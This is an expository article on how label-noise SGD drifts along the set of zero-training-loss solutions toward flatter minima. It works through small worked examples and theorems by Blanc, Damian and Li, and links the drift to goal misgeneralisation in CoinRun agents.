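# Drift of stochastic gradient descent along the set of zero-training-loss solutions

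## Why does reaching zero training loss not settle what a network has learned?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and such a network can usually match its examples exactly in infinitely many ways. These perfect fits can give different outputs on new inputs, so knowing that training reached a perfect fit, without knowing which one, is not enough to predict how the network will behave on those inputs.

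### Loss, gradients and noise

Write $\theta$ for the list of all $D$ parameters and $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on an input $x$. The training set holds $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, the desired output. The *loss* is a single number for how far the outputs are from the labels. A common choice is the mean squared error,

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,$$

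which is zero only if every output equals its label. That state is *interpolation*, and the parameter settings that achieve it make up the *zero-loss set*. (Classifiers more often use the cross-entropy loss, which can come close to zero but never gets there at finite parameter values. Exact results about zero-loss sets mostly concern squared loss for this reason.)

*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L$ collects the slope of the loss in each parameter, and each step goes against it:

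$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k).$$

The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set is expensive, so *stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD, uses a small random *batch* $B_k$ of examples at each step:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla L_{B_k}(\theta_k),\qquad L_{B}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)^2.$$

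The batch gradient is the full gradient plus noise that averages to zero over the random choice of batch. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) write SGD in this form in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. This lets one analysis cover many kinds of noise.

The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives, $H_{jk}=\partial^2 L/\partial\theta_j\,\partial\theta_k$, and it describes how the loss curves around a point. A large positive eigenvalue means the loss rises steeply along the corresponding eigenvector. A zero eigenvalue means the loss is flat along its eigenvector, to second order.

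### How large the set of perfect fits is

Each training example imposes one equation, $f_\theta(x_i)=y_i$, on the network's $D$ parameters. The online essay *How To Think About Overparameterized Models* counts the directions in which the parameters can still move. A small step $\delta$ from a perfect fit changes the output on example $i$ by $\nabla f_\theta(x_i)\cdot\delta$ to first order, and the step preserves the fit to that order if all $n$ changes are zero. This gives $n$ linear equations in the $D$ components of $\delta$, so at least $D-n$ independent directions remain free.

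Counting equations and unknowns does not quite prove that the zero-loss set has dimension $D-n$. For example, fitting the model $f=\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$ to one example with label 0 gives one equation in two unknowns, yet the only solution is the origin. The count fails because the gradient of the output vanishes there. As Li and colleagues note, a standard theorem of geometry (the preimage theorem) guarantees that the zero-loss set is a smooth surface of dimension exactly $D-n$ if the $n$ output gradients are linearly independent at every perfect fit.

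A case small enough to do by hand has two inputs and four parameters:

$$f_\theta(x_1,x_2)=ab\,x_1+cd\,x_2.$$

If the only training example is the input $(1,1)$ with label 1, the network fits it perfectly when $ab+cd=1$. The gradient of the output is $(b,a,d,c)$, which cannot be zero when $ab+cd=1$, so the zero-loss set is a smooth three-dimensional surface in four-dimensional parameter space. At every point on this surface, the Hessian of the loss has one positive eigenvalue, $2(a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2)$, and three zero eigenvalues.

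Adding a second example, the input $(0,1)$ with label 0, changes the conditions to $ab=1$ and $cd=0$ and reduces the dimension of the solution set to two. The equation $cd=0$ describes two lines that cross at $c=d=0$. At that crossing, the gradient of the output on the second example is zero and the solution set is not smooth. Changing the second label to any small nonzero number turns the crossing into a smooth curve.

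Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that if a network has a smooth activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input), its zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension $D-n$, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. With $b$ outputs per example, the dimension is $D-bn$. In the single-output case, wherever the surfaces for the individual examples cross with linearly independent normals, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue per data point and its other eigenvalues are zero, as in the four-parameter case. Whether the zero-loss set is non-empty depends on the architecture. Cooper showed that for one class of smooth activations, a last hidden layer with at least $n$ units is enough to make it non-empty.

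Even a network that is small by current standards can have a set of perfect fits with many dimensions. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and ten outputs has 795,010 parameters, and fitting the images imposes 600,000 equations, one for each output on each image. If the network satisfies them all and the gradients are independent, the set of perfect fits has 195,010 dimensions.

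### What the landscape theorems establish

Much of the theory of these surfaces grew out of a different concern, that training would get stuck at a bad local minimum, a point where no small step lowers the loss although much lower values exist elsewhere. Landscape theorems give conditions under which the loss surface has no such points. Most of these conditions are about width, the number of units in a layer.

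Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, studied deep networks with strictly increasing, piecewise linear activations and showed that the loss has no bad local valleys if one hidden layer has at least $n$ units and the later layers get progressively narrower. This means that from any starting point there is a continuous path along which the loss never rises and comes arbitrarily close to its best possible value. A loss with this property can still have bad local minima, because it may have a level plateau above the best value, and every point inside the plateau is a local minimum. Conversely, a loss with no bad local minima can still have a bad valley that slopes down forever towards a value above the best.

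Nguyen proved a stronger result for networks with $2n$ units in the first hidden layer. Every sublevel set, meaning the set of all parameter settings whose loss is at most some chosen value, is then connected, so all perfect fits lie in a single valley. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduced the requirement to $n+1$ units and showed that sublevel sets of two-layer networks can be disconnected with $n$ units. The perfect fits of the four-parameter model also become connected when a second unit is added, although its units are linear and the theorem does not cover it. With only $a$ and $b$, the perfect fits $ab=1$ form two separate curves, one with both numbers positive and one with both negative. Adding $c$ and $d$ joins them through the path $a=b=s$, $c=d=\sqrt{1-s^2}$, as $s$ runs from 1 to $-1$.

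Requiring widths above $n$ is restrictive. To establish connectedness this way, the MNIST network would need 60,001 units in its first layer instead of 1,000. Cooper (2020), in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, calls networks with more units per layer than examples "very wide" and says they are wider than those used in practice. Cooper adds that several groups have proved that bad local minima exist under assumptions mild enough to include some real networks.

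Other results require less width but establish less. According to *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), any network wider than the minimum needed to represent the target function has a connected surface of global minima. That surface may not contain all the perfect fits, since some two-layer networks have isolated ones for finite datasets.

For networks of ordinary size, the evidence for connectedness comes from experiments on *mode connectivity*. Researchers train two networks from different random starting points, then search for a path between them along which the loss stays low. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) lists successes for more than ten families of image classifier, mostly on small datasets, as well as for an image-generating diffusion model and a small model that matches images to captions. In several layers,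 however, its paths stop close to the second network without reaching it. The paths are usually curved. The loss tends to be high halfway along the straight line between two independently trained networks, unless they shared the early part of their training or the units of one are first reordered to match the other.

None of this describes what training does. Nguyen points out that connected sublevel sets do not ensure that gradient descent succeeds, since it can stall at saddle points or fail from a bad starting point. Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, bounds how far the loss must rise on a path between two low-loss points, but notes that the results are "not convergence theorems for gradient descent". Convergence theorems do exist for far wider networks, whose width grows as a power of $n$.

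Even when all their conditions hold, the landscape theorems show only that a perfect fit exists, that a descending path leads to one, or that paths connect them. They do not rank one perfect fit above another. If anything, connectedness leaves the choice more open. An isolated minimum would hold a network in place once it arrived, but on a connected surface no loss barrier separates one perfect fit from another.

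The essay *How To Think About Overparameterized Models* proposes that the random initial parameters mostly determine which perfect fit training reaches, because gradient descent runs to roughly the nearest one and the noise in SGD should average out. A commenter objected that gradient descent follows the local slope without reference to its starting point, so it need not end at the nearest perfect fit. The claim about noise is also doubtful, since noise with zero mean can still cause *drift*, a slow movement along the zero-loss set in a definite average direction.

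### Changing the parameters and changing the function

Some movement along the zero-loss set leaves what the network computes, and therefore its behaviour, unchanged. ReLU, the most common activation function, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by any $\alpha>0$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden ReLU unit, and its bias, by $\alpha$ and dividing the weights out of it by $\alpha$ therefore leaves the network's output the same for every input. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all settings connected by such rescalings a "scale orbit".

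Rescaling can still change quantities that depend on the parameters. In the four-parameter model, $(a,b,c,d)=(1,1,0,0)$ and $(10,0.1,0,0)$ both compute $f=x_1$, but the sharpness, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second, so a network can become much flatter without changing its behaviour.

Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, worked out how much of the parameter space is redundant in this way. Their opening example has one input, two hidden units, one output and seven parameters. For a typical range of parameter values, its graph is level, then bends upward, then bends again. Five numbers determine such a graph: the two bend points, the two slopes and the height of the level part. The remaining two of the seven directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged. At other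 parameter values, only two directions change the function and five are redundant. In general, a network has at least one redundant direction for each hidden unit.

If three training points lie on that graph, one on each straight piece, the zero-loss set has dimension $7-3=4$. Two of the four directions are the redundant ones. Moving along the other two shifts the bends sideways and adjusts the slopes, so the graph still passes through all three points but changes between and beyond them. For any network at a typical point, the number of directions that preserve the training outputs but change the function elsewhere is the functional dimension minus the number of independent constraints from the data. For the MNIST network, this number is at most 194,010, since 1,000 of the 195,010 free directions are rescalings.

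Changes of this second kind can be drastic. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) stamped a three-by-three-pixel box on images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at a position that depended on the class. A network trained on the stamped images learned to classify them by the box's position, while a second network, trained without boxes, learned to use the picture. Moving the box to a random position sharply lowered the first network's accuracy but did not affect the second's. The researchers still found simple curved paths between the two networks along which performance on the stamped images stayed high. They had to optimise those paths deliberately, and they required the loss to be low, not exactly zero.

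The same experiments give some reason to doubt that ordinary further training would follow such a path on its own. Lubana and colleagues trained a network on data in which 60% of the images had boxes, then trained it further on 2,500 images without boxes, which did not penalize it for relying on boxes. Afterwards, when they replaced the picture with one from another class but kept the box, the network still predicted the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.

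### Goals that fit the same training data

When a network controls an agent, differences of this kind can look like differences in the agent's goals. A *training-consistent goal* is one that would produce the trained behaviour on all the training data but may produce different behaviour elsewhere. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. In the usual version the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" call for the same moves in every training level. In the experiments of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the researchers trained agents on this version and then put the coin in random places. The agents still competently reached the end of the level but often missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication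 and a remedy. An agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level collected coins placed anywhere.

The four-parameter model can illustrate this. Let $x_1=1$ if the coin lies to the right, $x_2=1$ if the end of the level lies to the right, and let an output of 1 mean "go right". In training both inputs are always 1. The output depends only on the coin at $(1,1,0,0)$ and only on the end of the level at $(0,0,1,1)$, and both settings have zero loss. The path $a=b=s$, $c=d=\sqrt{1-s^2}$, with $s$ running from 1 to 0, connects them at zero loss. The output when the coin is to the left and the end of the level is to the right rises from 0 to 1 along this path. If we add the second training example from earlier, input $(0,1)$ with label 0, parameter changes that keep the loss at zero no longer affect the function. The more varied coin positions did roughly the same for the real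 agent.

The count $D-n$ does not carry over literally to a CoinRun agent, because the agent learns from rewards over a changing stream of levels. It would apply more directly to a network that learned to copy a coin-collecting player's moves from a fixed set of recordings. But in either case a perfect record in training is compatible with both goals, and the landscape theorems give no reason to expect one over the other. Does the drift determine which goal a network learns, by moving networks that already fit their data towards some training-consistent goals and away from others, or do the starting point, the architecture and the data mostly determine it before the drift has had time to act?

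## How can noise that averages to zero push the parameters in one direction?

The simplest case of this drift occurs with label noise, which is fresh random error in the training labels at every step. The error averages to zero, and so does its effect on each gradient. But it keeps the parameters slightly off the zero-loss set, where the gradient of the loss can have a small component along the set. This component points the same way whichever side of the set the parameters are on, so it adds up over many steps instead of cancelling. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) worked out this mechanism for smooth networks of any depth and width in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*.

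### Random kicks across the valley

Suppose SGD uses one example at a time. At each step it picks an example $i$ at random, adds to the label a random number $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and takes a gradient step on $\tfrac12(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i-\xi)^2$. (The factor $\tfrac12$ tidies the formulas. It halves the gradient and the Hessian compared with those of the loss used earlier.) The update is

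$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\big(f_{\theta_k}(x_i)-y_i-\xi_k\big)\,\nabla f_{\theta_k}(x_i).$$

When the network fits the true labels perfectly, $f_{\theta_k}(x_i)=y_i$ and the step reduces to $\eta\,\xi_k\nabla f_{\theta_k}(x_i)$. This random step remains however well the network fits. Blanc and colleagues point out that if the error is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability, the procedure is the same as ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice, with labels $y_i+\sigma$ and $y_i-\sigma$. No network can fit both copies, so the gradients are never all zero at once.

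At a perfect fit, each kick from label noise points along the output gradient of some example, which is perpendicular to the zero-loss set. If we picture the low-loss region as a valley with the zero-loss set as its floor, these kicks move the parameters only across the valley. The true loss has no slope on the floor either. As Li and colleagues remark, steady movement along the valley therefore looks impossible at first glance.

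### The jitter

Let $\delta$ be the displacement from a perfect fit $\theta^*$ along one eigenvector of the Hessian, with eigenvalue $\lambda>0$. For small displacements, each step removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of $\delta$ and adds a kick:

$$\delta_{k+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\delta_k+\eta\,\zeta_k .$$

The random term $\zeta_k$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\lambda$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ appears in the variance because the Hessian at a perfect fit is the average of $\nabla f_\theta(x_i)\nabla f_\theta(x_i)^\top$ over the examples, so $\lambda$ is also the mean squared component of the output gradients along that eigenvector.

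A process with steady random kicks and a pull towards a centre, proportional to the distance from it, is an *Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process*. (Strictly, the name belongs to the version in continuous time.) It forgets its starting point after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps and then settles into a stationary jitter, whose variance $V$ no longer changes from one step to the next. Setting $V=(1-\eta\lambda)^2V+\eta^2\sigma^2\lambda$ gives

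$$V=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2-\eta\lambda}\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2}.$$

A steeper direction receives stronger kicks but also a proportionally stronger pull, so at small learning rates the jitter is almost equally large in every steep direction, whatever its eigenvalue. The jitter is also uncorrelated between steep directions. Blanc and colleagues call this uniformity crucial because it gives the resulting push a simple form.

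### The push along the valley

Take a straight valley with position $t$ along it and $s$ across it, whose walls change steepness along the way:

$$L(s,t)=\tfrac12\lambda(t)\,s^2 .$$

The slope of this loss along the valley is $\tfrac12\lambda'(t)s^2$. It vanishes on the floor, where $s=0$. Off the floor it depends on $s^2$, so a displacement to the left and an equal displacement to the right produce the same push, towards smaller $\lambda$, where the valley is wider. Replacing $s^2$ by its average over the jitter, $\eta\sigma^2/2$, gives the average step along the valley:

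$$-\eta\cdot\tfrac12\lambda'(t)\cdot\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2}=-\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{4}\,\lambda'(t).$$

One factor of $\eta$ is the step size and the other comes from the variance of the jitter.

In a network with many steep directions, the second-order term in the Taylor expansion of the gradient does the same work. This term contains products of displacements. Products of displacements in two different steep directions average to zero, while each square averages to $\eta\sigma^2/2$. Adding up the squares leaves the derivative of the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the sharpness. The average step is therefore

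$$-\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{4}\,\nabla_T\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L,\qquad \operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla f_\theta(x_i)\|^2\ \text{ at a perfect fit,}$$

where $\nabla_T$ is the part of the gradient that lies along the zero-loss set. Li and colleagues obtain the same constant, $\tfrac14$, from a general formula. Nobody put the sharpness into the loss, but the drift reduces it as if someone had, which makes it the implicit regulariser for label noise.

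The second-order term also pushes across the valley, but the pull back to the floor is much stronger, so the push only shifts the centre of the jitter slightly. Along the floor, nothing pulls the parameters back, so even a push of order $\eta^2$ accumulates.

The parameters also receive random kicks along the valley, because the output gradients at a displaced point tilt slightly away from their directions on the floor. Each kick is roughly $\eta$ times a displacement of order $\sqrt\eta$, so it is of order $\eta^{3/2}$, which is larger than the average push. But the kicks have random signs, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After $\eta^{-2}$ steps, the kicks add up to a distance of order $\sqrt\eta$, which vanishes as $\eta$ goes to zero, while the pushes add up to a distance that does not shrink with $\eta$. At small learning rates, the movement therefore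 looks much more like a steady drift than a random walk.

### An example with two parameters

One unit of the four-parameter model is enough to follow this exactly. Let the output be $uv$ times the input, and let the only training example have input 1 and label 1, so that

$$L(u,v)=\tfrac12(uv-1)^2 .$$

The perfect fits form the hyperbola $uv=1$. On this curve, the Hessian has eigenvalues $u^2+v^2$ and zero, so the sharpness is $u^2+v^2$. On the branch where both parameters are positive, the sharpness is smallest at $u=v=1$, where it equals 2.

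Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, analyses this model with noisy labels. If $r=uv-1-\xi$ is the noisy residual, the updates are

$$u'=u-\eta r v,\qquad v'=v-\eta r u .$$

Squaring both and subtracting cancels the terms of first order in $r$, which are $-2\eta ruv$ in each square:

$$u'^2-v'^2=\big(u^2+\eta^2r^2v^2\big)-\big(v^2+\eta^2r^2u^2\big)=(1-\eta^2r^2)\,(u^2-v^2).$$

This identity holds exactly at every step, whatever the noise. The residual affects the imbalance $u^2-v^2$ only through $r^2$, so positive and negative label errors shrink it alike. Since $(u^2+v^2)^2=(u^2-v^2)^2+4(uv)^2$, the sharpness at a perfect fit is $\sqrt{(u^2-v^2)^2+4}$, which falls towards its minimum of 2 as the imbalance disappears. A single step can increase the size of the imbalance only if $|\eta r|>\sqrt2$, which at $\eta=0.05$ requires a residual above 28 in magnitude.

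Let $\eta=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.5$, and start at the perfect fit $u=3$, $v=1/3$. The imbalance is about 8.9 and the sharpness about 9.1. For very small steps, the average of $r^2$ is the variance of the label noise, 0.25, so each step multiplies the imbalance by about $1-0.000625$, and the imbalance halves in about 1,100 steps. The general formula for the drift gives the same rate, $\eta^2\sigma^2$ per step. The fit recovers far faster if something disturbs $uv$, because each step multiplies the average error by about $1-\eta(u^2+v^2)$, which is 0.54 at the starting point and 0.9 near $u=v=1$.

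At a learning rate of 0.05 the small-step estimate is somewhat too slow, because $r$ contains the jitter of $uv$ as well as the fresh label error. Near $u=v$, and for small noise, Hofmann finds that the imbalance shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{1-\eta},$$

which is 5% faster here. Hofmann's simulations at four noise levels agree well with this formula over most of the range $\eta<1$. As $\eta$ approaches 1 the formula goes to infinity, but the true rate does not, because the small-noise approximation fails there.

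The starting point in this example is far from balance, and the correction there is larger. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, give the stationary jitter for a learning rate that need not be tiny. Writing $S=u^2+v^2$, their formula makes the variance of $uv$ equal to $\eta S\sigma^2/(2-\eta S)$. Adding the variance of the fresh label error gives

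$$\text{average of } r^2=\frac{2\sigma^2}{2-\eta S}.$$

At $S=2$ this reproduces Hofmann's rate. At the starting point it makes the drift 30% faster than the small-step estimate, and the time to halve the imbalance falls to about 920 steps.

| Steps, small-step estimate | Steps, corrected | $u$ | $v$ | Imbalance | Sharpness | Jitter of $uv$ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 0.27 |
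| 1,110 | 920 | 2.16 | 0.46 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 0.19 |
| 2,220 | 1,930 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| 4,440 | 4,010 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.12 |

The values of $u$ and $v$ in the table leave out the jitter. Their product is 1 in every row, and the output depends only on the product. Over about 4,000 steps the sharpness falls by more than three quarters while the network goes on computing the same function, apart from a jitter that itself gets smaller. All the movement is rescaling, along a single scale orbit. (Without label noise the residual would die out, and the imbalance would stop changing.)

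### When the same mechanism changes the function

In the full four-parameter model, $f=ab\,x_1+cd\,x_2$ with the single training input $(1,1)$ and label 1, the drift can change the function as well. With label noise, each step multiplies $a+b$ and $c+d$ by the same factor, $1-\eta r$, and multiplies $a-b$ and $c-d$ by $1+\eta r$. The ratio of $a+b$ to $c+d$ therefore never changes. Meanwhile both imbalances, $a^2-b^2$ and $c^2-d^2$, shrink to zero exactly as before. The drift ends at $a=b$ and $c=d$ with $ab+cd=1$, up to jitter, and the constant ratio then fixes how the weight divides between the two inputs:

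$$ab\;\to\;\frac{(a_0+b_0)^2}{(a_0+b_0)^2+(c_0+d_0)^2},$$

where the subscript 0 marks the starting values.

In the CoinRun reading of this model, $ab$ is the weight on the coin and $cd$ the weight on the end of the level. Starting from $a=2$, $b=\tfrac14$ and $c=d=\sqrt{1/2}$, both weights are 0.5. The drift raises the weight on the coin to 0.72 and lowers the other to 0.28, which changes the network's behaviour whenever the coin and the end of the level lie in different directions. The coin gains weight because its unit starts out less balanced. Exchanging the starting values of the two units would favour the end of the level by the same amount. All the points where the drift can end have the same sharpness, 2, and the initial parameters determine which mixture of the two goals the network ends with.

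The identity for $u^2-v^2$ has a counterpart in wider networks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, study networks in which each hidden unit has a vector $\mathbf u$ of incoming weights and one outgoing weight $v$. One step on an input $\mathbf x$ changes the imbalance $\|\mathbf u\|^2-v^2$ by

$$-\eta^2r^2\Big((\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf x)^2-v^2\|\mathbf x\|^2\Big).$$

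With a one-dimensional input equal to 1, this is the two-parameter identity. With more dimensions, the bracket can be negative, for instance when $\mathbf u$ is nearly perpendicular to $\mathbf x$, so a step can increase the imbalance. Zhang and colleagues prove that such steps are rare early in training if the network is very wide and starts from a standard initialisation, which makes the outgoing weights small. The incoming weights then shrink on a time scale proportional to $1/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$, as in the small example. The first term in the change above, $\eta^2r^2(\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf x)^2$, is the square of the jump in $v$, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the shrinking of the first layer to the oscillation of the second.

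### What Blanc and colleagues proved

In its informal version, the theorem of Blanc and colleagues is that a perfect fit is an attractive fixed point of training with label noise if and only if it is a local minimum, among perfect fits, of

$$\mathrm{reg}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla f_\theta(x_i)\|^2 .$$

This is the mean squared gradient of the network's outputs, the same quantity as the sharpness above.

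The formal version is narrower. It covers about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps from a start within $\eta^{0.5}$ of a perfect fit $\theta^*$, and the result depends on whether the gradient of $\mathrm{reg}$ along the zero-loss set is zero at $\theta^*$. If the gradient is not zero, the parameters end at least a constant times $\eta^{0.4}$ away from $\theta^*$, and $\mathrm{reg}$ falls by an amount of order $\eta^{0.4}$. If it is zero, the parameters stay within $\eta^{0.44}$ of $\theta^*$ throughout. Both statements hold for all sufficiently small learning rates, with a probability that approaches 1 very quickly as $\eta$ shrinks. However, the ratio between the two distances grows slowly as $\eta$ shrinks. At $\eta=0.001$ they are about 0.063 and 0.048, ignoring constants.

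A local maximum or a saddle point of $\mathrm{reg}$ along the zero-loss set also has zero gradient, so it passes the formal test. The theorem therefore proves that training with label noise moves away from any perfect fit where $\mathrm{reg}$ still has a slope, but not that every perfect fit where the parameters linger for $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps is a local minimum. In the two-parameter example, this distinction doesn't matter because the only points with zero slope are the balanced ones, which are minima.

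The theorem assumes squared loss, bounded label noise and a model with bounded derivatives up to third order. It therefore applies to networks with smooth activations but not directly to ReLU networks, whose outputs have kinks.

### Why the natural time scale is $\eta^{-2}$ steps

Reaching the zero-loss set takes about $\eta^{-1}$ steps. A drift of order $\eta^2$ per step then takes about $\eta^{-2}$ steps to cover a fixed distance along the set. Li and colleagues therefore divide training at small learning rates into two phases. Halving the learning rate doubles the length of the first phase and quadruples the length of the second. In the two-parameter example, it would raise the small-step halving time from 1,100 steps to 4,400.

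The speed of the drift is also proportional to the variance of the noise. Cutting $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.05 would make the same drift take 110,000 steps instead of 1,100, and averaging over a batch of $B$ examples with independent label errors makes the drift $B$ times slower.

Blanc and colleagues saw the two time scales in an experiment on recovering an unknown matrix from linear measurements. The training error quickly fell to zero, while the test error took time proportional to $1/\eta^2$ to fall. Adam, a variant of SGD that scales the step for each parameter separately, has a similar slow phase, but *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) derives a different measure of sharpness that Adam reduces.

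The exponent 1.6 in the theorem comes from the method of proof. After $T$ steps the parameters have drifted about $\eta^2T$, which exceeds the jitter of order $\sqrt\eta$ only if $T$ is larger than $\eta^{-1.5}$. But the proof expands the loss around the single point $\theta^*$, and the expansion becomes less accurate as the parameters move away. The proof bounds the neglected terms at each step by about $\eta$ times the cube of the distance from $\theta^*$. Over $T$ steps they could add up to $\eta^7T^4$, which stays below the drift only while $T$ is smaller than $\eta^{-5/3}$. The choice $T=\eta^{-1.6}$ falls between these limits.

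The result is local because the distance it covers, about $\eta^{0.4}$, goes to zero with the learning rate, even though the number of steps grows. At $\eta=10^{-5}$ the theorem covers 100 million steps, in which the parameters move about 0.01. A movement of order one would take about 10 billion steps. In the two-parameter example, $\eta^{-1.6}$ is about 120 steps, enough to reduce the imbalance by 7% at the small-step rate. Damian and colleagues add that how small the learning rate must be depends on the dimension and the shape of the Hessian, and they think the resulting movement is too small to affect the network's predictions.

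Damian and colleagues explain why the theorem can't be extended to longer times by applying it again from each new endpoint. How small the learning rate must be, and how long the argument holds, both depend on the condition number of the Hessian, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest nonzero one. The Hessian changes as the parameters drift, and its smallest nonzero eigenvalue may approach zero. The jitter in that direction then takes longer to settle, and a learning rate that was small enough at the start may become too large. Damian and colleagues avoided the problem by bounding the error from the small eigenvalues directly, whereas Li and colleagues sped up time by a factor of $\eta^{-2}$ and followed only the slow movement along the zero-loss set.

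## What has been proved about training with label noise?

The theorem of Blanc and colleagues describes the drift only over a distance that shrinks to zero as the learning rate does. In 2021, Damian and colleagues proved that training with label noise comes close to a stationary point of the loss plus an explicit regulariser, at a learning rate that need not be tiny. The same year, Li and colleagues let the learning rate go to zero and derived an equation for the whole path along the zero-loss set. Their equation holds for label noise and for other kinds of gradient noise.

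### A regulariser that depends on the learning rate

Damian and colleagues studied SGD that draws a batch of $B$ examples at each step and adds $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ at random to each label. With the squared loss and its factor $\tfrac12$, as before, their theorem concerns the function

$$L(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B},\qquad R(\theta)=-\frac{1}{2\eta}\operatorname{tr}\log\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla^2L(\theta)\Big).$$

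Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation, so let $h_1,\dots,h_D$ stand for the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The matrix logarithm acts on each eigenvalue separately, which gives

$$R=-\frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_i\log\Big(1-\frac{\eta h_i}{2}\Big)=\sum_i\Big(\frac{h_i}{4}+\frac{\eta h_i^2}{16}+\frac{\eta^2h_i^3}{48}+\dots\Big).$$

As $\eta$ goes to zero, only the first term remains, and $R$ becomes a quarter of the sharpness.

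The logarithm in $R$ comes from the variance of the jitter, which is $\lambda/(2-\eta h)$ in a direction with eigenvalue $h$. In the push along the zero-loss set, the slope of $h$ is multiplied by half this variance, or $\lambda$ times a weight of $1/(4-2\eta h)$. This weight is the derivative of $R$ with respect to $h$. It is about 0.25 when $\eta h$ is small, 0.5 when $\eta h=1$ and 5 when $\eta h=1.9$. In the two-parameter example it is 0.32 at the starting point, which accounts for the 30% correction to the drift speed there.

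Near $\eta=2/h_{\max}$, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, $R$ therefore penalises almost only that eigenvalue. $R$ goes to infinity in this limit, so Damian and colleagues set $\eta=(2-\nu)/h_{\max}$ and divide $R$ by $\log(2/\nu)$ to keep it finite as $\nu$ goes to zero. The rescaled $R$ tends to $h_{\max}/4$ if the largest eigenvalue is unique. (The paper omits the factor $\tfrac14$.) A larger learning rate thus strengthens the regularisation through $\lambda$ and also shifts it towards the directions of highest curvature, while a smaller batch only strengthens it.

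### What the theorem guarantees

A stationary point of a function is a point where its gradient is zero. Damian and colleagues relax this definition because label noise keeps the parameters moving. They call $\theta$ an $(\varepsilon,\gamma)$-stationary point if some point within distance $\gamma$ of it has a gradient no larger than $\varepsilon$. They also divide $L+\lambda R$ by $\lambda$ before measuring the gradient. Otherwise, for small $\lambda$, every perfect fit would count as nearly stationary and the theorem would give no information about $R$.

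The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The network's outputs on the training examples, and their first and second derivatives, change at a bounded rate as the parameters change. This excludes ReLU networks.
- The learning rate is below $2/\ell$ by a fixed margin, where $\ell$ is an upper bound on the largest Hessian eigenvalue at any perfect fit.
- Near the perfect fits, $L\le\mu\|\nabla L\|^{1+\delta}$ for some constants $\mu>0$ and $0<\delta\le\tfrac12$. This is a Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz condition, and it rules out regions where the loss is positive but extremely flat. A valley with the profile $s^4$ satisfies it with $\delta=\tfrac13$.
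- Training starts very close to a point with very low loss.

Under these assumptions, if $\lambda$ is small enough for the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, the parameters reach an $(\varepsilon,\gamma)$-stationary point of $(L+\lambda R)/\lambda$ with high probability. This takes at most on the order of $\eta^{-1}\lambda^{-1-\delta}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. If $\delta=\tfrac12$ and only the learning rate shrinks, this bound grows as $\eta^{-2.5}$, somewhat faster than the natural $\eta^{-2}$. The bound also omits factors polynomial in the number of parameters and examples, so it does not give a usable number of steps for a real network.

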